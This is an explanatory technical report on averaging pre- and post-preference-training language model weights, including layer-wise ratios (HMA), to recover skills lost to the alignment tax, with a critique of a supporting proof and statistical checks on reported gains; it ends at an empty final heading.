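# Averaging Different Layers by Different Amounts to Recover Skills Lost in Preference Training

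## What does preference training cost a model, and how can averaging weights win it back?

Weight averaging takes little compute and can recover skills that a language model loses when its developers train it to give answers people prefer. It blends each weight from before that training with the same weight from after, producing a third model of the same size. The simplest version uses one ratio for the whole model. Later versions use different ratios for different layers, and some researchers restore whole layers to their earlier state.

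### Layers, weights and three checkpoints

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It splits its input into short pieces called tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers, from the lower layers near the input to the upper layers near the output. Each layer changes the numbers before passing them on. Nearly all such models are transformers, in which each layer has two components. Self-attention updates each token's numbers using those of the tokens before it, and a small feed-forward network then processes each token's numbers separately.

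A layer transforms the numbers it receives using its weights, the multipliers inside it. OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model that was the source of much of the early evidence on this subject, has 26 layers and about three billion weights. Training changes the values of the weights but not the model's design, so each weight in one version of a model has a counterpart in the same place in any other version.

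A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, and three checkpoints matter here. The pre-trained model has learned only from raw text. Developers then train it on example requests with good replies, a step called instruction tuning, to produce the starting model. Preference training turns the starting model into the aligned model.

Preference training has two common forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they would choose, and training adjusts the language model's weights to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

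### The alignment tax

Neither form rewards a model for staying good at French or arithmetic. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) raised the general worry that alignment might impose a "tax" on performance, but it mostly tested a mild intervention, steering models with a prompt. On two sets of Python problems, the larger models did better with the prompt than without it.

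Changing the weights was riskier. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a model with 1.3 billion weights scored higher than plain GPT-3 on two reading tests, DROP and SQuADv2, before preference training. When the researchers ran that training for twice the usual length, the model ended up scoring slightly lower than GPT-3 on both tests, even though they had mixed in pre-training text.

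The alignment tax is the drop in a model's other skills that preference training causes. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured it in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* on OpenLLaMA-3B, which they chose because it takes little compute to train and its pre-training text is public. They first tuned the model on ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT, to get a starting model for preference training. They then did the preference training on the "helpfulness and harmlessness" data, a public set of human choices between assistant replies.

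The researchers mainly used rejection sampling fine-tuning, a simple relative of RLHF. In each round, the model generates 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, and a reward model scores them. The researchers train the model on the best answer to each prompt, then start the next round with the updated model. They ran ten rounds and checked their main findings with DPO and with PPO, the classic RLHF algorithm.

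The tests covered three skills:

- common sense, measured by the share of right answers on ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, PIQA and RACE;
- reading comprehension, on SQuAD and DROP, where the F1 score measures how far the model's answer overlaps with the reference answer;
- translation from French to English, on the WMT 2014 set, where the BLEU score counts short word sequences that match a human translation.

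RACE fits oddly in the "common sense" group because it consists of reading passages from school examinations, so the group's score also partly measures reading.

Over the rounds, the reward rose while translation and reading comprehension kept falling. Common sense improved at first and then fell too. Lin and colleagues plot these declines and call them "pronounced". They measure them against the starting model, so any skills already lost in instruction tuning are not counted. The reward is a score from a model trained to stand in for human judges.

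### One ratio for the whole model

Write θ for the weights of the aligned model and θ₀ for those of the starting model. Uniform averaging computes

θ_avg = α·θ + (1 − α)·θ₀

where α, the aligned weight, is a number from 0 to 1. Take one weight out of the three billion, and suppose it stood at 0.80 in the starting model and preference training moved it to 1.20. At α = 1 the blend contains 1 × 1.20 + 0 × 0.80 = 1.20, which is the aligned model's value. At α = 0.5 it contains 0.60 + 0.40 = 1.00, halfway between. At α = 0 preference training leaves no trace and the weight is back at 0.80. The same sum then runs for the other weights with the same α. Lin and colleagues apply it to the weight matrices inside self-attention and the feed-forward networks, which hold most of a model's weights.

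From here on, α is the aligned model's share of the average, so α = 1 gives the aligned model and α = 0 gives the earlier checkpoint. Where a paper defines α as the earlier checkpoint's share, this report gives one minus the paper's value.

The blending happens after training, so a developer can try another α without training anything again. Each α yields a model with its own reward and its own score for retained skill. Plotted on a graph of reward against skill, these models trace a path from the starting model, which has its skills intact but a low reward, to the aligned model, which has a high reward but less skill. The trade-off curve, or Pareto front, consists of the best pairs of scores, those that no other setting of the same method beats on both.

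Comparing whole curves is the only fair way to compare methods, because a method that barely trains the model will preserve its skills but gain little reward. Suppose two methods both reach a reward of 2, and one leaves the model with a reading score of 40 and the other with 36 (invented numbers). The first method is better at that reward, and if it also leaves a higher score at every other reward, it is better overall.

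Lin and colleagues drew such curves for a range of remedies. They stopped training early, penalised moving the weights away from θ₀, restricted the form of weight changes (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA), penalised answers that departed from the starting model's, and averaged checkpoints during training. All of these reduced the tax but also lowered reward. Plain averaging after training had a better curve than nearly every other method.

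Averaging clearly lost only to experience replay, which mixes pre-training text back into preference training. Replay preserved reading comprehension better than averaging did, but it did worse on common sense and translation. The researchers replayed up to 1.6 billion tokens of pre-training text, four times the amount of preference data. That is only about 0.13 per cent of the 1.2 trillion tokens in the pre-training set, though the researchers put the share at 0.03 per cent. Most developers of open models do not publish their pre-training text, which replay requires.

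Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2 as a default, which they say reduces the tax without hurting the reward. Under the formula, that setting keeps only a fifth of what preference training changed. Their claim that the reward is unharmed seems to conflict with their own finding that every remedy gives up some reward. *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024) reports the more expected trade-off, in which averaging an RLHF model with its starting model brought language benchmarks back to about the starting model's level but lowered the reward.

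According to *Model Merging* (2026), people commonly blend a fine-tuned model with its base to recover lost general skills, for instance when training on animal sounds or robotics has damaged the model's ability to follow instructions. The paper adds that few have studied this practice systematically.

### A similar gain in calibration, and its price

Besides accuracy, a model can lose calibration, the match between its confidence and how often it is right. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) studied this in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*. A well-calibrated model that is 70 per cent sure of each of a hundred answers gets about seventy of them right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. An error of zero means perfect calibration.

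Unlike Lin and colleagues, they blended the pre-trained versions of Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 with the developers' instruction-following versions, so going from α = 0 to α = 1 covers both instruction tuning and preference training. Calibration got much worse over that range. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Gemma-3 models' average confidence rose from around 40 per cent to over 90 per cent with no matching gain in accuracy.

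Blending reversed much of this. The table gives results for Gemma-3-12B, which has 12 billion weights. MMLU-Pro is a broad exam with up to ten options per question, and IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a word limit. The MATH scores cover only the hardest problems in that set. On ToxiGen, a higher score means less toxic output.

| α | MMLU-Pro accuracy (%) | MMLU-Pro calibration error | IFEval (%) | MATH (%) | ToxiGen |
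|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pre-trained) | 42.4 | 0.024 | 19.4 | 16.3 | 43.2 |
| 0.4 | 44.3 | 0.219 | 40.7 | 38.8 | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 0.352 | 55.5 | 48.5 | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.430 | 76.2 | 55.1 | 58.2 |
| 1 (released) | 39.8 | 0.533 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 86.4 |

At α = 0.4, the blend scores higher on MMLU-Pro than both models it averages, by 1.9 points over the pre-trained model and 4.4 over the released one, with less than half the released model's calibration error. The 27-billion-weight Gemma blend also beats both of its source models at α = 0.5, scoring 51.9 against their 49.4 and 47.8. Hu and colleagues say they have no formal theory of why a blend can outscore both models. They suggest informally that post-training pushes a model into a narrow valley where it is overconfident, and that averaging moves it back towards a broader region.

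The right-hand columns show the drawbacks of averaging. The α that is best for exam questions cuts the model's score on following instructions nearly in half. Moving only a tenth of the way back to the pre-trained model, to α = 0.9, barely changes the IFEval and MATH scores, but the ToxiGen score falls from 86.4 to 58.2, about two-thirds of the way down to the pre-trained model's. Hu and colleagues say that no blend is less safe than the pre-trained model, which anyone can already download. Their ToxiGen figures for Qwen2.5-7B slightly contradict this, since all nine blends score between 1 and 2.5 points below the pre-trained version. The shortfall is small, but anyone averaging a model for release would want to check its safety as well as the skills it recovers.

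Averaging can also fail. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) counted a question as forgotten if a model answered it correctly before a stage of training and incorrectly after it. They then blended three 7-billion-weight models with their base checkpoints. Even a small share of the base model's weights worsened Qwen2.5-Coder, which had been trained further on code, and severely worsened OpenThinker3, which had been trained on worked reasoning. An earlier OpenThinker model improved slightly overall but still forgot a moderate amount.

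None of the three involves preference training, so the result does not directly contradict Lin and colleagues. Harmon and colleagues suspect that the weights in their pairs had drifted further apart than is usual in merging work. If they are right, averaging works better when the weights have moved only a little, as they often do in preference training. They also found low to moderate forgetting in most of the training pipelines they examined, so current models may have less lost skill to recover than the older papers suggest.

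### Why the same ratio everywhere?

All of these experiments use a single averaging ratio, α, for the whole network. But the formula works on one weight at a time, so each of OpenLLaMA-3B's 26 layers could have its own α. If the lost translation skill depended mainly on some layers and the gain in reward mainly on others, a single α would have to give up part of one to recover the other, while separate ratios might keep both. Hu and colleagues call varying the ratio by layer a promising next step, but they did not try it. Lin and colleagues had already averaged the lower, middle and upper layers separately and got visibly different trade-offs. They built on that result to develop heterogeneous model averaging (HMA), which learns an α for each part of the model.

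## Does feature diversity explain why averaging lower layers helps?

Remedies for the alignment tax usually lower the reward somewhat, but one experiment by Lin and colleagues seems to be an exception. They averaged only the lowest eight of OpenLLaMA-3B's 26 layers with the starting model and kept the other 18 from the aligned model. Both the reward and the language skills improved. They attribute this to feature diversity, meaning that the two models rely on partly different clues, and a blend that uses more clues is harder to mislead. They support this explanation with a theorem, Proposition 5.1.

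The theorem holds for averaging two models' outputs. Lin and colleagues averaged weights, which in their simplified model gives a smaller gain or none.

### An idea from image recognition

The feature diversity theory began with image classifiers. WiSE-FT (*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, 2021) blends the weights of a pre-trained image model with those of a copy fine-tuned for a particular task. The blended model does unusually well on images unlike those in the fine-tuning set. Lin, Tan and colleagues tried to explain why in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023). Yong Lin is a first author of both this paper and the one on the alignment tax.

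They compared CLIP, a general image model, with a copy fine-tuned on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and with a blend of the two. They tested all three on five variants of ImageNet, including sketches and objects photographed at odd angles. Average accuracy was 58.1 per cent for CLIP, 53.8 for the fine-tuned copy and 63.0 for the blend. The blend also got a substantial number of images right that both source models got wrong. On two of the five variants, the share of such images was larger than the blend's accuracy gain over the better source model.

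Their example is a photograph of a dog with brown fur standing on grass. Two models were trained on pictures in which camels had brown fur and cows stood on grass. One uses body shape and background and scores the photograph 0.4 for dog, 0.6 for cow and 0 for camel. The other uses body shape and fur and scores it 0.4 for dog, 0 for cow and 0.6 for camel. Both are wrong, but averaging their scores gives the right answer, with 0.4 for dog and 0.3 for each of the others. Body shape supports dog in both models, while the misleading clues support different animals, so averaging dilutes them.

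They also tested this on artificial data, handwritten digits with 32 coloured patches. In training, every patch's colour matched the digit. In testing, each patch could lose its match with a set probability. When that probability was 70 per cent, two networks trained from different random starts scored 71.1 and 71.8 per cent, and adding their outputs gave 78.6. At 90 per cent, the figures were 26.0, 26.6 and 29.3. When the digits carried only one coloured clue, both networks learned it and combining them gained little. This is good evidence that different clues help, but the experiment added the networks' outputs and did not mix their weights.

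### Votes from unreliable clues

Lin and colleagues adapted this theory to the alignment tax, keeping only the unreliable clues. Suppose a question has K possible answers, called labels. The input has many features, each of which points to one label. During training, every feature points to the right label. At test time, each feature independently breaks with probability p and then points to a label drawn at random from all K, including the right one. Lin and colleagues call such features weak. With two labels and p = 0.9, a feature holds 10 per cent of the time and is right by chance in half of the other 90 per cent, so it is right 55 per cent of the time, slightly better than a coin toss.

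The model that uses these features has two layers. The lower layer, Φ, is a list of zeros and ones that selects which features to use. The upper layer, w, turns the selected features into a score for each label. Training gives every selected feature the same weight, so the model predicts the label that the largest number of them point to. The theory also assumes that random noise is small and that no feature can be mistaken for another.

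Take two tasks, a and b, with a model for each, f_a and f_b. Each model uses n features, and n_o of those appear in both models. The tasks may share all their labels or none, regardless of how many features the models share. As Lin and colleagues point out, two models can both recognise dogs while one uses shape and the other uses texture. A model that recognises dogs and one that recognises cats can both use shape.

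They take task a to be the language skills, with f_a as the starting model, and task b to be alignment, with f_b as the aligned model.

How often is a single model right? With two labels, count a vote for the right label as +1 and a vote for the wrong one as −1. A vote is worth 1 − p on average, so n votes give an average lead of (1 − p)n. Luck makes the lead vary, but the spread grows only as √n because independent mistakes partly cancel. What matters is the ratio of lead to spread:

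r = (1 − p)n / √n = (1 − p)√n

This leaves out a factor that depends only on p, which the function F_p restores when it converts r into an accuracy. For two labels, F_p(r) is the probability that a draw from a normal distribution with mean r and variance p(2 − p) is above zero. A higher r always means a higher accuracy.

### Proposition 5.1 and its proof

The gain from averaging, ξ, is the change in accuracy when the averaged model replaces f_a on task a and f_b on task b, averaged over the two tasks. Write ξ_same for the gain when the tasks have the same labels and ξ_none for the gain when they have none in common. Proposition 5.1 is:

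ξ_same − ξ_none = F_p( √2·(1 − p)n / √(n + n_o) ) − F_p( (1 − p)√n ) ≥ 0

The two sides are equal when n_o = n, that is, when both models use exactly the same features.

The proof treats the two kinds of task separately. When the labels are the same, averaging pools all 2n votes from the two models, so the average lead doubles to 2(1 − p)n. If the models share no features, the votes are independent and the spread grows only by a factor of √2, so the ratio of lead to spread also rises by a factor of √2. A feature that both models use is counted twice, even when it is wrong. With n_o such features, the spread increases to √(2n + 2n_o), and dividing the lead by this gives the first term of the formula.

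If the tasks have no labels in common, f_b is not trained on the labels of task a. Because training penalises large weights, f_b's upper layer keeps a weight of exactly zero for those labels. On task a, f_b therefore adds nothing to the average, which gives the same answers as f_a alone. The same is true of f_a on task b. The gain is zero, so the difference in the formula equals the gain for tasks with the same labels.

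With two labels, n = 20 and p = 0.9, a single model has r = 0.1 × √20 = 0.447 and is right about 67.3 per cent of the time. If two models have no features in common, averaging them raises r to 0.632 and accuracy to 73.7 per cent. If they share 10 of their 20 features, the printed formula gives r = 0.516 and an accuracy of 69.8 per cent. F_p is an approximation for large n, but it is close here. An exact count of the votes, with ties split evenly, gives 67.1 per cent for one model and 69.7 per cent for the average of two that share 10 features.

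### Averaging outputs and averaging weights

The trouble is in the definition of the average. In the appendix, Lin and colleagues define the averaged model by averaging the weights of each layer and then running the input through the result:

f_avg(x) = ¼ (w_a + w_b)ᵀ ( x(Φ_a + Φ_b) )

A feature that only one model uses appears once in the sum of the lower layers and once in the sum of the upper layers, so it contributes 1 × 1 = 1 vote. A feature that both models use appears twice in each sum, so it contributes 2 × 2 = 4 votes. The proof counts two votes for the shared feature, which would be correct if the models were run separately and their outputs added.

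With four votes for each common feature, the average lead is (1 − p)(2n + 2n_o) and the spread is √(2n + 14n_o). The ratio becomes:

r = √2·(1 − p)(n + n_o) / √(n + 7n_o)

In the earlier paper, Lin, Tan and colleagues give one proposition for averaged outputs and another for averaged weights, and they explain the difference between two votes and four. If every feature is unreliable, their result for weights reduces to the expression above, and their result for outputs reduces to the one in Proposition 5.1. The later proof cites the result for outputs even though its own definition is the one for weights, which looks like a simple citation mix-up.

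The table compares the two formulas for the worked case. A single model scores 67.3 per cent.

| Features in common (of 20) | Accuracy, averaged outputs (%) | Accuracy, averaged weights (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.7 | 73.7 |
| 5 | 71.5 | 68.4 |
| 10 | 69.8 | 67.3 |
| 15 | 68.5 | 67.2 |
| 20 | 67.3 | 67.3 |

With five features in common, most of the gain from averaging weights is gone, and with ten there is none left. The new ratio equals a single model's when (n − n_o)(n − 2n_o) = 0, so for any n and p, averaging breaks even when the models share half their features or all of them. Between those points it does slightly worse, by at most about 1 per cent of r. An exact count for ten common features gives 67.3 per cent against 67.1 for one model, so the near-zero gain does not come from the bell-curve approximation. The ten common features have 40 of the 60 votes, so when several of them are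 wrong at once, the other features cannot outvote them.

The break-even point is the same for other weights on the aligned model. If the blend takes a share α from f_b, a feature in both models counts fully, one that only f_a uses counts (1 − α)², and one that only f_b uses counts α². For any α strictly between 0 and 1, averaging helps only if the models share fewer than half their features. The size of the gain depends on α. At α = 0.2, the value Lin and colleagues recommend, features found only in the aligned model count 0.04 each. Even with no shared features, accuracy in the worked case then reaches only 68.3 per cent, against 73.7 per cent for an equal mix.

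The half of the proof about unrelated tasks has the same flaw. The upper layer of f_b does have zero weight for the labels of task a. But the upper layer of f_a still reads whatever the averaged lower layer passes up, and that includes f_b's copy of every common feature. The proof drops this term. Putting it back gives common features two votes on task a and f_a's other features one, so that:

r = (1 − p)(n + n_o) / √(n + 3n_o)

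This is never higher than a single model's ratio. With ten of 20 features in common it is 66.5 per cent, so averaging unrelated models would do a little harm, whereas according to the proof it would have no effect.

The inequality in Proposition 5.1 still holds. Tasks with the same labels do better than unrelated ones whenever n_o is less than n, though the size of the difference changes. But the inequality doesn't show that averaging brings a real improvement. Once the models share more than half their features, both kinds of task lose from averaging, and related tasks do better only because they lose less.

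### Can the theory be repaired?

One possible defence is that the two procedures may give nearly the same result in real networks. According to *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021), averaging weights is equivalent to combining outputs if the network behaves linearly around those weights. That paper is about image models trained to resist deliberately misleading inputs, and such models tend to be locally linear. In the two-layer model here, averaged outputs and averaged weights differ by ¼(w_a − w_b)ᵀx(Φ_a − Φ_b), the product of the changes in the two layers. If preference training moves both layers only slightly, this product is very small and the printed formula is close to correct.

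But the aligned model starts as a copy of the starting model. If training has moved it only slightly, which would justify using the printed formula, it probably still uses nearly all the same features. Then n_o is close to n, most of the diversity the formula depends on is gone, and it also predicts almost no gain.

A better repair is to restore the original theory's invariant features, such as an animal's shape, which always point to the right label. Lin and colleagues simplified the mathematics by keeping only spurious features, such as the background, which may not. Counting a common feature four times is harmful if it is often wrong but helpful if it is always right.

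Suppose that both models in the worked case also share one reliable feature, and that ten of the 20 weak features are common to both. By the original formulas, a single model now scores 75.0 per cent, averaged weights score 77.3 and averaged outputs 78.2. The shared reliable feature is enough to raise the gain from averaging weights from zero to 2.3 points. Much of that gain comes from the blend giving extra weight to something both models already agree on, so it would be odd to attribute that part to diversity.

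Lin, Tan and colleagues looked for signs of this in CLIP and its fine-tuned copy. Averaging weights beat averaging outputs on the ImageNet variants, where both models plausibly rely on the same reliable features. It did no better on four datasets with other labels (scenes, car models, textures and food). These results fit the theory, but the researchers did not observe the features directly. They conjecture that models share more of their reliable features than of their unreliable ones, and add that it is hard to tell which kind a model uses on real data.

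For CLIP, the researchers could map which regions of an image each model relied on, and the maps differed between the pre-trained and fine-tuned models. There is no comparable test for language models. Lin and colleagues do not measure n_o in OpenLLaMA-3B, so nobody knows whether it is above or below the halfway point.

### From one layer to 26

Even a corrected Proposition 5.1 would not cover lower layers, because it describes a model with a single layer that selects features and a classifier on top. Lin and colleagues extend it to a 26-layer transformer by an argument they call an analogy.

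The argument starts from earlier research, which found that the lower layers of a deep network capture simpler features than the upper ones. Tasks look more alike at this lower level. For instance, a better representation of words could help a model both translate and write answers that people like. Proposition 5.1 gives a larger gain for tasks that are more alike, so averaging the lower layers "could potentially" help both the language skills and the reward more than averaging the upper ones.

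The claim about low-level features is plausible, but the three papers cited for it all study networks that process images. Applying it to language models is a further assumption. Two other difficulties are more serious.

The gain depends on the tasks being alike and the models using different features for them, and these conditions are hard to meet together. Lower layers are a good candidate for the first condition but a poor one for the second. If translation and polite conversation both depend on the same representation of words, the starting model and the aligned model will probably keep using the same one. Lin and colleagues' theorem distinguishes common labels from common features, but the analogy supports only common labels. It also stretches the meaning of "label". A language model chooses every token from the same vocabulary, whatever the task, so it isn't clear what it would mean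 for two tasks to have the same labels in layer 3 and different ones in layer 24.

The other difficulty is that the experiment averaged only the lower part of the network, whereas the theorem averages everything. The two-layer model can represent the experiment directly if we keep f_b's upper layer and average only the lower layers. The features that only f_a used reach the upper layer, but that layer gives them no weight, since f_b never learned to use them. The features that only f_b used arrive at half strength, and the common ones at full strength. This gives the same r as for unrelated tasks, (1 − p)(n + n_o) / √(n + 3n_o), which never exceeds the r of f_b alone. So the simplified model predicts no gain in the experiment it is supposed to explain.

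The upper layers of a real aligned model were trained from the starting model's upper layers, so they probably still respond to what the starting model's lower layers produce. This could help defend the theory, but the theory leaves it out, because each upper layer in its simplified model learns from scratch on its own features. The theory helped Lin and colleagues decide to look at layers separately, which worked well, but it is a weak explanation of what they then found.

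### Other explanations, and how to tell them apart

A more mundane explanation is that preference training hardly changes the lower layers, so moving them partway back would reduce the reward very little. This could explain why the reward did not fall, but it does not easily explain why both scores rose, since undoing a tiny change should have a tiny effect on skills too. That objection is not decisive, because small changes near the input pass through every layer above them. Lin and colleagues do not say how far the weights in each layer moved, but anyone with both checkpoints can work it out by subtracting one from the other. A fairer test would move the lower, middle and upper layers back by the same total distance and compare the scores.

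Another possibility is that training on a limited set of prompts makes the lower layers drift in directions that help neither the reward nor the older skills. Averaging would then shrink these accidental changes and improve both scores, even without a second set of features. Hu and colleagues informally describe a similar idea, in which post-training pushes a model into a narrow valley.

Sweeping α in the lower layers alone would help to distinguish diversity from drift. If diversity explains the benefit, both sets of lower weights contribute, and a mixture of them should score best. If the lower layers have mostly drifted, scores should keep improving for most of the way back to the starting model's weights, and restoring those layers completely should do about as well as mixing them. If the lower layers have hardly changed, α should make little difference.

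Overconfidence is a third possible explanation, from the same paper as the diversity theory. Lin, Tan and colleagues prove that a blend suffers when one source model has much larger weights than the other, and so much more confident outputs. In their example, with a few reliable and a few unreliable features, the blend loses more than 3.4 points at p = 0.9 if the confident model's weights are more than √5 times too large in both layers. Fine-tuned CLIP is overconfident. On the hardest ImageNet variant, its average confidence was over 70 per cent, while its accuracy was 37 per cent.

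They tried three corrections, the first two of which also serve as a small test of unequal ratios. Changing the fine-tuned model's share only in the final layer, with an equal mix everywhere else, left average accuracy at 63.0 per cent. Lowering its share throughout the network raised accuracy to 64.1 per cent, although they picked the best share separately for each test set, which inflates the result. Retraining the fine-tuned copy with methods that curb overconfidence raised it to 64.9 per cent. The excess in that image model was evidently spread through the layers rather than confined to the last one.

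Preference training could have a similar effect on a language model, and it might distort the reward in particular. Lin and colleagues measured reward on answers sampled from the model's predicted probabilities at the standard temperature of 1. Temperature controls how strongly the model favours its most likely next token. A blend whose predictions are slightly more or less confident will produce different answers, and possibly a different reward, even if its knowledge is unchanged. Measuring the reward again at several temperatures would show how much of the rise comes from this change in confidence. The multiple-choice scores are a useful control, because scaling all of a model's scores by the same factor does not change which option ranks first.

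The most direct test of diversity, and the one that started the theory, is to count the questions that both source models get wrong and the blend gets right. There should be a good number of these if the blend draws on two different sets of clues, and very few if the lower layers have barely moved. ARC, PIQA and RACE all have clear right answers, so the count would need no new training, only the question-by-question tracking that Harmon and colleagues used for forgotten answers. Some questions will flip by chance, so the count needs a baseline, such as the starting model blended with a copy of itself with random changes of the same size. Lin and colleagues report only averages for each group of tests, which cannot show whether the blend answers questions that neither source model could.

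## How much do unequal ratios gain over one shared ratio?

Nobody seems to have published a number for this gain. Lin and colleagues report that HMA consistently beat uniform averaging across three kinds of preference training and on a second family of models. But they show the gap only in plots, and their one table of scores compares HMA with models that weren't averaged.

HMA divides a model into K parts, usually three, each of them a block of consecutive layers, and learns a separate ratio α for each part. It does this by fitting the blended model to about 2,000 high-reward answers from the aligned model, while keeping the average of the ratios at a chosen value.

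### Better curves, but by how much?

The main comparison uses OpenLLaMA-3B with K = 3, so the parts have eight, nine and nine layers. For rejection sampling fine-tuning and for DPO, Lin and colleagues varied the average α from 0.1 to 0.6 and drew one trade-off curve for HMA and one for uniform averaging. They repeated the comparison with PPO, and for all three algorithms they plotted reward against reading comprehension, common sense and translation. They report that HMA can "consistently push forward" the curve, but they don't give a typical gain in reward or in any of the skills.

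Before building HMA, they tried unequal ratios by hand. They began with a shared α of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 and then lowered it by 0.1, either in the upper part alone or in both the middle and upper parts. Some of these combinations beat the uniform curve, and some beat it on all the benchmarks. This result is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on any learning procedure.

Surprisingly, though, these blends keep more of the aligned model in the lower layers than in the upper ones. In the earlier experiment, mixing only the lower layers improved both reward and skills, which might suggest keeping less of the aligned model there. The two results can both be true, because the earlier experiment left the other 18 layers fully aligned, whereas here every part already consists mostly of the starting model. But the hand-set ratios did not test mixing the lower layers most, which is what the earlier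 result suggests.

HMA also had more tuning than uniform averaging. Lin and colleagues tried ten values, from 0 to 0.9, of a setting that limits how far apart the ratios can be, "to get the best model". They also tested a penalty on ratios that differed from the shared value. They do not say which scores decided the best model. If they used the scores in the plots, part of the gap comes from picking the best of several tries, while uniform averaging had only one try at each α.

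The PPO curves need similar caution. PPO training was unstable and sometimes collapsed, so the researchers ran it with three random seeds and kept the best result. Another developer may therefore see a different gap.

### More parts raise the reward and lower reading scores

Lin and colleagues split the model from rejection sampling fine-tuning into K = 3, 6 and 9 parts, each with its own ratio, and tested average ratios of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. At the same average, more parts gave a higher reward but worse reading comprehension. The trade-off curve got slightly worse as K rose, though even with nine parts it stayed above the curve for uniform averaging.

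They attribute this to overfitting, but their fuller explanation is closer to over-specialisation, in which having more ratios to adjust lets the method optimise more strongly for the reward. Overfitting in the usual sense would mean that the ratios fit quirks of the 2,000 answers and do badly on new prompts. Nine numbers are very few to overfit on 2,000 answers, and a bad fit would not have raised the reward, as happened here.

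The ratios are fitted only to reproduce the aligned model's answers, not to preserve reading or translation, and the fixed average is the main constraint on them. With more parts, the fit can keep more of the aligned model's weights in the layers that matter most for those answers, even if this harms other skills. More data would fix ordinary overfitting but not this problem, so fitting the nine ratios again on 20,000 answers would show which of the two is the cause.

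The experiments probably held the average ratio at α, as the main text describes, although the method's printed formula makes the ratios add up to α. Under that formula, setting α to 0.2 would give an average ratio of about 0.07 with three parts and 0.02 with nine. The blend would move back towards the starting model as K grew, so the reward should have fallen, but it rose.

The paper's text and tables do not list the learned ratios, so it is unclear how unequal they were. The published training settings would barely change them. Rejection sampling fine-tuning makes one pass over the data, one answer at a time, at a learning rate of 0.00002. HMA computes the ratios from a set of adjustable numbers. With Adam, the most common optimiser, each of those numbers moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, so by at most about 0.04 after 2,000 steps. If the ratios all started at 0.2, they would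 end within roughly 0.01 of that value.

A difference that small should hardly show up on a plot, but the curves differ, and they change with K. Perhaps the ratios started out unequal, or the code used other settings. If the ratios started out unequal, much of HMA's gain would come from the initial guess and from the search over how far apart the ratios could be, and little from learning. Lin and colleagues have released their code, so anyone can check by printing the ratios before and after fitting.

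### The same comparison on a 7-billion-weight model

Lin and colleagues then tested Zephyr-7B-β, an open chat model that its developers made by applying DPO to an instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B. They used AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of user requests on which a judge compares two models' answers. Their judge was PairRM, a small public model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer.

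They tested average α values of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and HMA again did better than uniform averaging. The two methods must give the same model at 0 and 1, because ratios between 0 and 1 can only average 0 or 1 if they are all equal, so HMA could have done better only at the other four settings. This is the only published comparison of the two methods on a model of this size, and its results are also shown only as curves.

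GPT-4 judged the last test. The table gives the results for Zephyr-7B-β and Zephyr-7B-Gemma, a similar model based on Google's Gemma-7B. The win rate is the share of requests on which the judge preferred the model's answer to GPT-4's. HMA used an average α of 0.2.

| Model | Win rate (%) | Reading (F1) | Common sense (%) | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10 | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
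| with HMA | 9.32 | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| with HMA | 11.5 | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

HMA scores higher in every column, but the table doesn't isolate the benefit of unequal ratios because it has no results for uniform averaging. Uniform averaging at α = 0.2 also moves the model most of the way back to its starting weights, so it would probably recover some reading and translation skill too. Lin and colleagues explain that a limited GPT-4 quota kept them to a single comparison. Only the win rate needs GPT-4, though, so they could have reported the other three columns for uniform averaging with little extra work.

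A row for the model before DPO would also have helped. The HMA blend keeps, on average, only a fifth of the change DPO made, yet it wins slightly more often than the full DPO model. The first fifth of the change may produce most of the improvement. But if the instruction-tuned model already won about 8 per cent of comparisons before DPO, there was little preference gain to preserve, and HMA's win rate is very weak evidence that blending preserves it.

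### Is 1.2 points more than chance?

The largest gain in win rate is 1.22 points, for Zephyr-7B-β. Lin and colleagues do not report how many prompts they used, so the estimate here is based on the assumption that they used all 805 in the standard AlpacaEval set.

Treat each prompt as a win or a loss. If p is the win rate and N the number of prompts, the standard error of one win rate is √(p(1 − p)/N). For the difference between two independent win rates, the two variances add:

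√( (0.081 × 0.919 + 0.0932 × 0.9068) / 805 ) ≈ 0.014

The gain of 1.22 points has a standard error of 1.4. Its 95 per cent interval runs from about −1.5 to +4.0 points, so the data are compatible with HMA making the model a little worse. For Zephyr-7B-Gemma, the gain is 0.2 points, with a standard error of 1.6. The conclusion does not depend much on the figure of 805 prompts, because a gain of 1.22 points would need about 4,100 prompts to stand out clearly from chance.

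That calculation is somewhat too pessimistic because both models answered the same prompts, and prompts that both win or both lose don't affect the difference. The gain of 1.22 points is about ten prompts out of 805. If HMA won 18 prompts that the original model lost, and lost 8 that the original model won, the gain would just reach the usual threshold of about two standard errors. If it won 40 and lost 30, the gain would be only 1.2 standard errors. The paper does not report these counts, but the second case seems more likely, given how easily a rewording can change a judge's verdict.

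The evidence for the skill gains is stronger. SQuAD and DROP have roughly ten thousand evaluation questions each. If the researchers used all of them, chance would rarely shift the average of the two scores by more than about one point, and that average rose by 1.46 points in one model and 1.30 in the other. The translation gains, 0.68 and 0.62, are also similar in the two models. The common-sense gains, 0.21 and 0.1, are too small to distinguish from zero. So HMA at α = 0.2 probably recovers some reading skill in these models without a detectable loss in win rate.

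### Later tests

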